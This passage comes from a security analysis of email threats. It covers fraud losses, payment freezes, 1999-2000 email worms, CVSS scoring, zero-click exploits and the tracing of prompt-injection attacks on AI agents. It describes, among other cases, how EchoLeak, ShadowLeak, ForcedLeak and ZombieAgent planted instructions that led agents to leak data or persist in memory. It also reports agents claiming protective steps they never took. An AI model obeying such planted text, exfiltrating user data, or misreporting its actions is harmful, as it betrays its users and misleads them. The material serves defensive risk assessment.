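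After a site appeared in the feed that Lee and colleagues monitored, it stayed online for a median of 5.46 hours and an average of 54 hours. The average is higher because some sites lasted for weeks. Both figures leave out the time before the feed listed the site, when most of the PayPal victims arrived. They also reflect more than defenders' speed, because attackers abandon sites themselves.

Sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with under two hours for those that barely changed. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the changes help sites survive. It is at least as plausible that sites that survive longer change more because they have far more time to do so.

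### Holding the payment

The last control matters most for business email compromise, in which an attacker tries to get a payment by posing as a supplier, lawyer or manager, or by taking over that person's mailbox. Most of the money lost this way is sent by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop (2026).

The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how a freeze works. The victim notices the fraud, asks the sending bank to recall the money and files a complaint with the FBI. If the case meets the criteria, an FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. The process therefore depends on a person noticing the fraud before the criminals move the money.

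The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 3,900 such cases in 2025, with $679 million frozen out of $1.16 billion, a success rate of 58%. The rate was 61% for domestic transfers and, by subtraction, about 52% for international ones. Somebody had reported each of these cases, and the FBI had judged it worth pursuing. The frozen money equals about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year, so 58% would be far too high an estimate for the average fraudulent payment.

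The report's success stories show how much depends on timing. In March 2025, an elderly home buyer in Missouri followed emailed instructions and wired $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. After the buyer complained, the bank froze the account at the FBI's request. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank recalled it.

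### Do the losses fit the claim?

If downstream controls absorbed nearly all the harm, reported losses should be small. The latest official figures, for 2025, are not:

| Category | Source | Reports | Reported losses | Average per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and spoofing | FBI | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,130 |
| Business email compromise | FBI | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
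| Imposter scams | FTC (2026) | Over 1 million | $3.5 billion | About $3,500 |

The count of imposter reports comes from testimony by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC's figures include scams by phone, text message and social media, so they don't measure the harm from email alone. The rows shouldn't be added together, because the FTC collects reports from other government agencies and its figures may overlap with the FBI's.

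Both agencies miss most cases. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), only 13% of scam victims said they had reported the scam to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Multiplying reported losses by eight to correct for this would probably overstate the total, since people have more reason to report a large loss than a small one.

Business email compromise produced about an eighth as many complaints as phishing but 14 times the losses. Suppose that at the firm with 1,000 employees and 400 missed messages a year, 200 of those messages ask for a payment, and one in 1,000 of these succeeds with no money recovered. The firm should expect to make one such payment every five years, and at $123,000 per payment, the expected loss is $24,600 a year. Suppose the other 200 messages lead to fake login pages, 2% of recipients submit a password, and 15% of those submissions end in fraud. At $1,130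 per fraud, the expected loss is about $680 a year.

The one-in-1,000 rate is an assumption. A stolen business password can also cost far more than the average loss reported in a phishing complaint, especially if the attacker uses it to send false invoices. But the calculation shows how a scam that fails 99.9% of the time can dominate a firm's losses.

Losses are similarly uneven among individuals. PaymentsJournal reports that around 80% of the people who reported an imposter scam to the FTC lost no money. The other roughly 200,000 lost about $17,500 on average. The median loss was much smaller, $700 according to Quartz (2026), because a few victims lose their savings. Among Americans aged 60 and over, losses of $100,000 or more made up 68% of the money reported lost to fraud in 2024. The 20% who lost money don't show how often scams succeed, because most people who delete a scam message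 never report it.

### Harm undone and harm passed on

A bank that recalls a transfer before the criminals withdraw the money undoes the financial harm. If it instead refunds a card payment from its own funds, the bank takes the loss, though the customer's accounts look the same in both cases.

An organisation should therefore record its own loss and the total loss separately. Suppose it pays $50,000 to a fake supplier, recovers $20,000 and receives $25,000 from an insurer. Its own loss is $5,000, but criminals still have $30,000. The organisation may be justified in not buying a better filter when it loses only $5,000, but the $30,000 is what matters to society.

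Reversing a payment is least dependable for the methods that account for the largest losses. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that people named credit cards most often as the payment method in fraud reports for 2025, but bank payments accounted for the largest losses, followed by cryptocurrency. Legal action recovers little. Since 2024, the FTC has obtained just over $70 million for consumers under its rule against impersonation, about 2% of what people reported losing to imposters in 2025 alone.

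People disagree about who should bear the rest. Banking Dive (2025) reports that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the operator of the payment service Zelle and three of its owner banks, then dropped the case after the change of administration. Some people who lost no money to an imposter still gave away personal data, which no bank can recall.

### When the action comes from the user's own session

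Business email compromise is the closest human precedent for a misled agent. The victim pays from their usual computer and account, so controls meant to detect intruders don't flag the payment. A misled agent working in its user's session gets past these controls in the same way.

Early tests suggest that agents are weakest where the fewest controls remain. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed web agents on reconstructed scam sites, where they made payments more readily than they gave away credentials. Passkeys can't stop a payment that the agent makes itself. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated conversations with scammers, and every model verified less than 32% of the claims it could have checked. Agents also reported protective steps, such as calling the police, that they had never taken. A user who relies on the agent's summary may therefore notice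 a fraud too late to recall the payment.

For each control, the checklist gives its likely value in this situation and the question to settle before counting on it.

| Control | If the action comes from the user's own session | Question to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser warning | Works only if the attack uses a listed web page | Does the agent's browser check the blocklist, and does a warning actually stop the agent? |
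| Second factor or passkey | No protection if the service asks only at login | Does the service ask again before a payment or data export, and can the agent answer? |
| Unusual-login detection | Little protection, since the account and device are familiar | Does the service also look for unusual recipients, amounts or downloads? |
| Takedown of the site | Protects later victims only, and only if there is a site | Could the attack succeed through email alone? |
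| Bank's hold on a payment | Can still work | Who, other than the agent, would notice the payment, and how soon? |

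## Finding attacks that never needed a person to act

Step 2 of the argument for tolerating misses is that most missed messages do harm only if a person acts on them. Email had exceptions long before anyone connected a language model to an inbox. An organisation should look for these exceptions before it puts a click rate into the formula, because an attack that runs by itself does not depend on clicks.

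### Melissa, BubbleBoy and KAK

The Melissa virus began spreading on Friday, 26 March 1999, as a Word document attached to an email. CERT/CC (1999), the computer emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that if the recipient opened the document with macros enabled, a macro mailed copies to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read. By Monday, according to an FAQ that CERT/CC (1999) published in May, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers. One site received 32,000 copies within 45 minutes.

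Despite that speed, receiving the email did no harm by itself. Melissa spread only when people opened the attachment, so CERT/CC declined to call it a worm.

BubbleBoy, which appeared later the same year, removed that condition. F-Secure's *Bubbleboy* describes it as the first worm able to spread by email without anyone opening an attachment. It ran when the recipient opened the message in Outlook, or as soon as the message appeared in the preview pane in Outlook Express. CBS News pointed out at the time that many people had escaped Melissa by deleting the emails unread. Trying this with BubbleBoy could run the worm, because selecting a message to delete it also displayed it in the preview pane.

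KAK, which followed within months, used the same trick and was harder to notice. Microsoft's *Security Patch Available for the KakWorm Virus* explains that the worm attached itself to legitimate outgoing emails as a signature. Because the message and its sender were real, even a careful reader had no false story to detect.

BubbleBoy hardly spread. By June 2000, CERT/CC had received no direct reports of infections, but it was still receiving reports of KAK. Computable (2000), a Dutch computing magazine, reported that KAK accounted for 17% of that year's calls to the antivirus company Sophos. LoveLetter, or ILOVEYOU, accounted for 14.5%, although it relied on people opening an attachment. Calls to one company are a crude measure, and KAK was active all year while LoveLetter's outbreak was short. Still, attacks that needed a person to act could spread widely, as Melissa did when enough people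 opened its attachment to overwhelm mail systems in a weekend.

### Changing the software

CERT/CC's *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* (2000) explains that BubbleBoy and KAK exploited the same mistake by Microsoft, which had wrongly marked a software component called Scriptlet.Typelib "safe for scripting". Components of this kind, called ActiveX controls, could be used by scripts if they carried that mark, and Scriptlet.Typelib can create and change files on the user's computer. Outlook and Outlook Express used Internet Explorer to display emails formatted like web pages, and these emails could contain scripts, which are small programs that run when the page appears. A script in a stranger's email could therefore write to the disk without the user's approval. More generally, a program processed untrusted content while holding powers that the sender should never have been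 able to use.

Microsoft (1999) had published a patch on 31 August 1999, before either worm appeared. The patch covered two controls that carried the same incorrect mark. It removed the mark from Scriptlet.Typelib, so Internet Explorer would ask the user before loading that control. It stopped Internet Explorer from ever loading the other control, a diagnostic component called Eyedog.

The first fix made the attack depend on a person again, and the second removed the capability. ITPro Today's *Outlook Tips and Techniques* (2000) describes disabling as much safer than prompting. A user who sees a prompt has to click No to avoid trouble, but if the software disables the function, the malicious code never runs, whatever the user does.

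Microsoft made a broader change in June 2000 with a security update for Outlook. The update opened all web-formatted email in Internet Explorer's "Restricted" zone and, according to a later Microsoft bulletin, turned off scripts and ActiveX controls there. It also made Outlook ask before another program sent mail in the user's name, with No as the default answer. Microsoft acknowledged that the update would make its software less capable and harder to use.

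The first advice against Melissa had relied more on recognising the virus. CERT/CC told organisations to block messages with its signature at the mail server, update their virus scanners and encourage users to disable macros. It warned that pattern-matching filters were only a stopgap, because they would fail once the virus changed. By May, Melissa was already spreading in Word documents renamed as RTF files, which scanners did not check for macros by default. Turning off scripts in email stops every attack that depends on them, including new ones, without having to recognise each variant.

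Defenders changed software against both attacks that needed a person to act and attacks that ran on their own. According to Indiana University's *What is the Microsoft Outlook E-mail Security Update?*, Microsoft developed the Outlook update in response to viruses like Melissa and ILOVEYOU, which both needed a person. Disabling macros also removes a capability. But against attacks that ran on their own, defenders had no good alternative to changing the software, because advice to be careful with attachments was useless.

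Software fixes also take time to work. KAK spread throughout 2000 even though a patch had existed since August 1999. Computerworld reported that Klez was the most common virus in Sophos's records in 2002, with 24% of reports. Like KAK, it could run when someone opened or previewed an email.

### A phone that opens the message itself

BubbleBoy still needed someone to display the email, but in a zero-click attack the device processes the malicious content without the victim doing anything with it.

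Project Zero (2026), a security research team at Google, demonstrated such an attack on Google's Pixel 9 phone. Google Messages automatically transcribes incoming audio attachments, so the phone decodes the audio file before the user opens the message. The researchers found a flaw in the Dolby decoder that most Android phones use for this. With one further exploit, they went from an incoming message to root access, or full control of the phone. Project Zero's *A 0-click exploit chain for the Pixel 10* adds that the Dolby flaw existed across all of Android until a patch in January 2026, and that adapting this part of the attack to the Pixel 10 was fairly easy.

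This was a demonstration by specialists, so it shows that the attack is possible, but not how often criminals use one like it. Project Zero attributes the larger zero-click risk more generally to AI features that help people search and understand their messages, because these features often need to decode a file before anyone opens it. It also found a second program on the Pixel 9 that decoded incoming audio, and could not fully establish why. If experts at the phone's manufacturer couldn't fully explain this, an ordinary IT department can't assume it knows which programs open incoming messages.

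For attacks like these, the formula uses the chance that the device is vulnerable instead of the chance that the reader takes the harmful action. With a true zero-click attack, the chance that the message is read also drops out, because the software always processes it.

If employees act on 2% of the 400 messages the filter misses each year, the firm with 1,000 employees should expect eight harmful actions a year. If all 400 instead carried an attack that runs on arrival, and 30% of the firm's devices lacked the patch, the firm should expect 120 successful attacks. Phishing training would not prevent any of them. Halving the miss rate would reduce the number to 60, and patching the remaining devices would prevent them all.

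### How severity scores record the human step

Security teams often rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains it, includes a measure called user interaction. In version 3.1 the value is "None" if an attacker can exploit the flaw without any user's involvement, and "Required" if a user must do something first. This value enters the part of the score that measures how easy the flaw is to exploit:

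**Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction**

CVSS assigns user interaction a value of 0.85 if the attack needs none and 0.62 if it needs some. Suppose an attacker can exploit a flaw over a network (0.85), with low complexity (0.77) and no existing privileges (0.85). The flaw has a high impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data or systems (0.56 each), and the damage stays within the part of the system that contains the flaw (unchanged scope). The impact term is then 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³], or 5.87.

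| | No user action needed | User action needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84 |
| Impact | 5.87 | 5.87 |
| Sum | 9.76 | 8.71 |
| Score, rounded up to one decimal | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Rating | Critical | High |

So the human step changes the score by one point out of ten. If the two constants were probabilities, an attack that needs a person would succeed 73% as often as one that doesn't. In the Zurich experiment, only 7.6% of the simulated emails without a warning led to the harmful action.

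But the constants are not probabilities, and they don't come from data on how often people act. FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then adjusted the formula with the consultancy Deloitte & Touche until the scores roughly matched those levels. The score also adds impact to exploitability, whereas the expected-harm formula multiplies its factors, so even a drastic change in likelihood changes the score only modestly. If the constant for a required action were 7.6% of the constant for no action, the flaw in the example would still score 6.2. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* emphasises that CVSS measures severity and should not be the only tool for assessing risk.

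There is still a decent argument for the small gap in scores, because someone at a large firm will almost certainly take the required step. But for one person who receives a single malicious message, the need for a human step offers much more protection than the score reflects.

CVSS also covers only software flaws. The email that fooled Hunt exploited none, so it would have no score and would not appear in a list of vulnerabilities sorted by severity.

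Version 3.1 puts BubbleBoy and Melissa in the same category, since displaying a message and opening an attachment are both user actions. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides the category in two. "Passive" interaction is limited and involuntary, such as using a website that displays malicious content when the page loads. "Active" interaction means a specific, conscious step, such as importing a file or accepting a security warning. Applied to the attacks described above, the definitions give these results:

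| Attack | What the recipient must do | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Melissa | Open the attachment with macros enabled | Required | Active |
| BubbleBoy and KAK | Display the message | Required | Passive |
| Audio message to a Pixel 9 | Nothing | None | None |

The newer division, between active and passive steps, is more useful for judging filter misses. A click rate is relevant to an active step but not to a passive one, which is part of reading email. Microsoft's patch for Scriptlet.Typelib would have moved KAK from passive to active, because the user then had to accept a prompt.

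Agents are harder to fit into the categories. The definition in CERT/CC's *User Interaction* depends on whether "a separate user (or user-initiated process)" must take part. Someone who tells an agent to summarise the inbox has started a process but done nothing with the malicious email in particular, so two people scoring the same flaw could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as interaction.

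### How many breaches begin without deception

Exploited vulnerabilities are now the most common way into an organisation, accounting for 31% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 dataset, excluding those caused by errors or by insiders misusing their access. Phishing accounted for 16%, stolen or misused credentials for 13%, and pretexting, in which the attacker builds trust with an invented story, for 6%. Even a perfect defence against phishing and pretexting would not have stopped the breaches in the largest category.

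The 31% is not the share of attacks that needed no person, because some vulnerabilities work only after a user opens a file. The category also includes flaws in any software, whether or not email was involved. Verizon also found a human element in 62% of breaches, up from 60% a year earlier. Exploitation rose, but phishing stayed at 16%, and credential abuse lost its lead. These figures support only half of Verizon's summary that hackers are moving from tricking people to exploiting systems.

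The percentages are also shares of breaches, not of losses. Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised, so the percentages leave out a company that pays a false invoice without exposing any data. The share of breaches that began with deception is therefore a poor guide to how much of the damage deception caused.

Slow patching is still a problem, 26 years after KAK. In Verizon's 2025 data, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

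### Filter the message or remove the capability?

An organisation can find attacks that need no human action by asking what each kind of incoming content would do if nobody touched it. This requires a list of the programs that open messages automatically, including those that handle previews, search indexing and transcription. If none of them could cause harm, click and submission rates are the right numbers to use. If any could, the next step is to find out what would stop an attack that the filter doesn't recognise.

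| Defence | Example | If the filter misses a new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise the message | Mail-server signatures for Melissa | The attack reaches the inbox |
| Ask the user | The prompt before loading Scriptlet.Typelib | The attack runs if the user agrees |
| Fix the flaw | The Dolby patch | The attack fails on updated devices, unless it uses a different flaw |
| Remove the capability | No scripts in email | The attack fails, and so do legitimate uses |

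Fixing a flaw is easy to confuse with removing a capability because both arrive as software updates. Before Project Zero examined the Dolby decoder, one of its researchers had reported a flaw in another audio decoder, on Samsung phones. After a patch for either flaw, the phone still decodes strangers' audio files without the user asking, so the next decoder flaw may be just as exposed. Transcribing a message only when the user requests it would keep attackers from reaching a flaw this way, but it would be less convenient.

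Sometimes the capability is worth keeping, and then the filter has to miss far fewer malicious messages. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of malicious messages, and 2% of those lead a person to take the harmful action. If the same messages instead ran automatically on every device, the filter would have to cut its miss rate to 0.002% to keep the expected harm the same.

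## Tracing an attack when an agent reads and acts

A malicious email can mislead an agent without exploiting a software flaw and without persuading a person. Neither a list of missing patches nor a click rate is enough to estimate the harm in that case. Someone has to trace the path from the incoming message to the damage, and five questions cover it:

1. What content from outsiders does the agent read?
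2. What makes it start reading?
3. Which private data and accounts can it reach?
4. Which actions can it take, and by what routes can data leave?
5. Where would a person see anything, and when?

Outside content can reach an agent through places people don't usually think of as an inbox. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes one example, ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. Noma's researchers planted instructions in the description field of a website's contact form, which was stored in the customer database. When an employee later asked the agent to process that sales lead, the agent followed the instructions and sent customer data to an outside server.

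The sender of an email writes the subject and body, while the mail service supplies the sender's address and the message's ID. Telling the agent to trust only known senders can fail, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, because an attacker can format the body so that the model mistakes part of it for a second email from somebody the user knows. The mail software still has the correct sender on record, so ordinary software should apply any rule about senders, without relying on the model's reading of the email.

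O'Reilly recommends listing all of the agent's actions and sorting them by the worst result if one happens when it shouldn't. Willison (2025), a software developer, uses a quicker test called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak that data. The test only covers data theft, though, and an agent that can pay invoices or delete files is dangerous even without access to private data. In OpenAI's broader version, the attacker needs a way to influence the agent (a source) and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a sink).

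### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using its user's emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to steal data through it with a single email, and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs what happened.

The researchers worded the email as a normal request to its human recipient and included no malware. It got past the classifier that Microsoft used to detect prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot searched the mailbox and files for relevant material, retrieved the researchers' email along with it, and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included an image whose web address contained private data. The employee's app automatically tried to load the image, and that request sent the data out. Microsoft allowed images only from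 approved domains, so the researchers routed the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses.

| Question | Answer for EchoLeak |
| --- | --- |
| Outside content | Any email that reached the inbox |
| What starts the reading | A question to Copilot that leads it to retrieve the email |
| Private data | The emails and files that the user can open |
| Actions and routes out | Copilot could not send email, but its answers could contain images |
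| What a person sees | Something like a broken image, at about the moment the data leaves |

It is easy to miss a way for data to leave the system. An assistant that only writes text is low-risk only if the app that displays the text doesn't load anything from outside. A Forcepoint researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* calls a browser assistant that can only summarise "low-risk". Someone who looked only at Copilot's tools might have called it low-risk too, since it couldn't send email.

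The researchers also had a version that used a link instead of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed one way of writing them. In this version the data left only if the employee clicked, so whether a click rate was relevant to EchoLeak depended on how an app displayed an answer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both recorded that the attack needed no user interaction. But Reddy and Gujral assume the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally, and an employee who never asked it anything would have been safe.

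### How much a person still does

"No user interaction" therefore covers quite different situations. Four degrees of human involvement are worth separating:

- Click needed: the assistant shows a link, and nothing happens unless the user clicks it.
- Ordinary request: the user asks for something else, and the assistant meets the malicious content while doing it.
- Unattended: a scheduled or automatic task reads the content with nobody present.
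- Stored for later: the agent saves the attacker's instructions and follows them in later sessions.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, as invisible characters. The user still had to click the link, so the estimate should include a click rate. But a rate measured on emails may be too low, because this link appears in the assistant's own answer. Underhill (2026), in *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, reports that the security company Permiso used emails to insert fake security alerts into Copilot's summaries. One of its researchers said the text became much more convincing there. That is only an impression, and an organisation that wants a measured click rate would have to run a simulation with links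 in summaries.

Most of the well-known demonstrations begin with an ordinary request from the user. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and asked for research on the day's emails. One email was disguised as a message about a staff restructuring and described sending an employee's name and address as an authorised compliance task. The agent found those details in another email and sent them to the attacker's server. Radware's first versions, which asked for the data more directly, had all failed. Radware reported the attack to OpenAI in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

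OpenAI has published part of an attack email that outside researchers reported to it in 2025, and the text matches an email that Radware published. OpenAI says the attack worked 50% of the time in testing, while Radware reports 100% in repeated tests. Neither company says how many attempts it made. They may have tested different versions, since Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report.

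Both figures are for a polished attack on a product that OpenAI has since changed, not for the average malicious email. They also depend on what the user asked. In OpenAI's test, the user told the agent to check "every source" that might have information about a new-employee process, which led it to an email about staff. A narrower request might have given a lower rate.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a similar case that OpenAI produced itself. The company trained a language model to attack Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent. The attacking model planted an email in a test inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. The missing reply might have alerted the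 user, but only after the letter had gone. The attacking model could read the agent's private reasoning, which a criminal could not. OpenAI used the result to train a more resistant version of the agent.

In March, the security company Zenity (2026) announced PleaseFix, a family of attacks on browsers with agents. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* describes one in which a user asked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser to accept a meeting invitation. Hidden instructions in the invitation led the agent to open files on the user's computer and send their contents away in under a minute. Comet displayed safety warnings, but only after the data had been sent. Perplexity blocked access to local files before Zenity published, and Zenity then got around the block twice.

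If an agent sorts the inbox unattended at 2 a.m. and its user looks at the result at 9, an attacker has seven hours before anyone could call the bank. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, accepts that an attack may be possible "without any input directly from the user". Public evidence of such attacks is thin. Zenity (2025) announced attacks on several business agents, including ones built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and said they needed no user action. But Zenity also uses the label "0click" for PleaseFix attacks that begin with a user's request, so the label alone doesn't show whether a user was present. An organisation can identify its own unattended agents by checking which ones run on a schedule or start when a message arrives.

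Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026) describes an attack in which an email plants instructions in an agent's long-term memory, where the agent normally keeps its user's preferences. The agent can then carry out the attacker's task whenever the user asks for anything, even if the user deletes the email. Radware adds that such an agent could collect addresses from the mailbox and send similar emails to new victims, much as the Melissa virus mailed itself to people's contacts in 1999.

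Attackers can also use browser history. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes how a single click, by the user or the agent, can plant false entries that the agent later treats as facts about the user. The entries remain until the user clears the history.

Storage describes how long an attack lasts, and any of the other three degrees can describe how it began. A map of the attack's path should record both. If an agent with a poisoned memory handles 20 requests a month and nobody checks its memory for three months, one successful email could have caused harm in 60 requests.

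| Case | Product | What the user did | Degree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot flaw of 2024 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicked a link in the answer | Click needed |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked a question about work | Ordinary request |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Asked for research on the day's emails | Ordinary request |
| Resignation letter | ChatGPT Atlas | Asked for an out-of-office reply | Ordinary request |
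| PleaseFix: calendar invitation | Comet | Asked the agent to accept a meeting | Ordinary request |
| PleaseFix: planted history | Atlas, Edge and Gemini in Chrome | Clicked a link, unless the agent did | Stored for later |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | Asked for something like an inbox summary | Stored for later |

### What "zero-click" leaves out

Security companies call most of these attacks zero-click. Radware uses the term for ShadowLeak because nobody has to click or open a malicious link, and "ordinary assistant tasks trigger the exfiltration". The term is fair, since the user does nothing with the malicious message. But ShadowLeak still depends on an assistant task, whereas in the Pixel 9 attack the phone decoded the audio file even if its owner never touched it.

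The user's request delays the attack but does not guard against it. Hunt could have noticed that something was wrong from the sender's odd address or the password field that stayed empty. A user who asks an agent for an out-of-office reply sees neither the malicious email nor the agent reading it.

The delay doesn't help much either, because the email stays in the mailbox. Suppose each question to an assistant has a 10% chance of making it retrieve the malicious email, and the assistant follows the email's instructions half the times it retrieves it. Each question then carries a 5% risk, and over 20 questions the chance that the attack succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is probably too high because it treats the questions as independent, and an assistant that refuses once may well refuse again. Still, an agent may read the email again a week later, while a person who has ignored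 a phishing email usually doesn't go back to it.

For this reason, the expected-harm formula must replace the chance that a reader takes the harmful action with two numbers: the chance that a request or scheduled task causes the agent to read the message before anyone deletes it, and the chance that the agent then does what the attacker wants. An organisation can estimate the first from its usage logs but needs an attack test to estimate the second.

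### Controls the agent has already passed

An agent working in its user's session is already logged in, and the demonstrations show that many other safeguards may not stop it either.

| Safeguard | Demonstration | Why it didn't help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login and second factor | Atlas sent phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp | The user had already logged in |
| Password manager | Comet gave the attacker an entire 1Password vault | The user had left the extension unlocked |
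| Password reset by email | Claude in Chrome took over Slack, X and Claude accounts | The attack already had access to the mailbox |
| Block on completing a purchase | Atlas filled an Amazon cart with the attacker's delivery address | Atlas asked Amazon's own assistant to place the order |
| Company network monitoring | ShadowLeak | The data left from OpenAI's servers |
| List of approved destinations | ForcedLeak | An approved domain had expired, and the researchers bought it for about $5 |

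The attack on Claude in Chrome is the most instructive for email, because it began with one malicious message and a request to summarise the inbox. Zenity copied the victim's Gmail, shared their entire Google Drive and then used password resets to reach accounts outside the browser session. The resets worked because many services treat access to an inbox as proof of identity. The attack also succeeded in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

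Some of these gaps are hard to close. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity told OpenAI about the Atlas attacks in January 2026, but that there is no easy patch because the browser is meant to read web content and act on it across logged-in sites. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) accuses browser makers of deliberately dismantling decades of protections, such as the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. Bargury is technology chief at Zenity, which sells protection for agents, but the company's demonstrations include working attacks on five browsers.

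A user can restore some of the protection that the agent bypasses by limiting where it is logged in. OpenAI recommends running the Atlas agent logged out when the task doesn't need the user's accounts, and otherwise logging in only to the sites it needs. An attacker who misleads a logged-out agent still has to get past the login page. Logging out doesn't work for an email agent's main job, which requires access to the mailbox, but the agent rarely needs to be logged in to a shop or a bank at the same time.

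When tracing a path, then, an organisation should give credit only to safeguards that come after the agent's decision.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers or the vendors' own testers carried out every attack in the table of cases, but descriptions of the attacks often obscure this. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, which is true in the sense that Copilot was a commercial product with real customers, but Microsoft reported no known exploitation against those customers. O'Reilly writes that production systems "started getting hit" in late 2025, but its main example, ForcedLeak, was also disclosed by researchers. A flaw in a real product, an attempt by a real attacker and a loss by a real victim each need separate evidence.

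The absence of known victims is only partly reassuring. EchoLeak looked like a broken image, and ShadowLeak left no trace on the customer's network, so a victim would have had little reason to report anything. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record for EchoLeak, lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment was made three days after Microsoft published the flaw. Vendors can see more than their customers because the attacks pass through the vendors' servers. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that a further check covers the rest, but it publishes no counts.

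The best evidence of real attempts comes from web pages, because anyone can search them. Google scanned monthly archives of two to three billion pages for known injection patterns, had a model sort the candidates, and checked the results by hand. Many of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. The genuine injections were mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no count, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

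In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the more alarming conclusion that attackers are "actively" using prompt injection as a weapon. Its twelve published cases include pages with instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal, make a donation, buy running shoes and delete a database. One scam advertisement contained 24 attempts to get an automated reviewer to approve it.

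The two reports disagree less than they seem to. Unit 42 rates a case's severity by its author's intent, so a one-line order telling an agent to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent would obey. Google considered similar commands unlikely to succeed. The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%). Neither report documents an agent that made a payment or deleted anything, and Unit 42 knows of no confirmed success against a deployed ad reviewer.

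Unit 42's data help show what a filter would have to recognise. Attackers most often placed their instructions in plain visible text (37.8%), so removing hidden text would leave many of them in place. Social engineering, such as claiming authority, made up 85.2% of the methods for getting past a model's safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler found two more organised campaigns, which pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would find them. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam.

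For email, the clearest first-hand evidence concerns marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies, all real businesses, and were typically behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened an assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. These attempts need a click, and their effects persist if they work, but Microsoft found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Stealing data would take more than a planted recommendation, but Microsoft's findings show that people outside research labs already write instructions for other people's assistants.

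Counting the emails that match a detection signature can overstate the number of attacks on AI assistants. From 9 February 2026, a Microsoft signature designed to find invisible instructions for AI in emails began to match far more messages, and the number stayed high on weekdays for about three months. Microsoft (2026) investigated and found that the increase came from ordinary phishing aimed at people. The attacker had used the same invisible characters to split words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise them.

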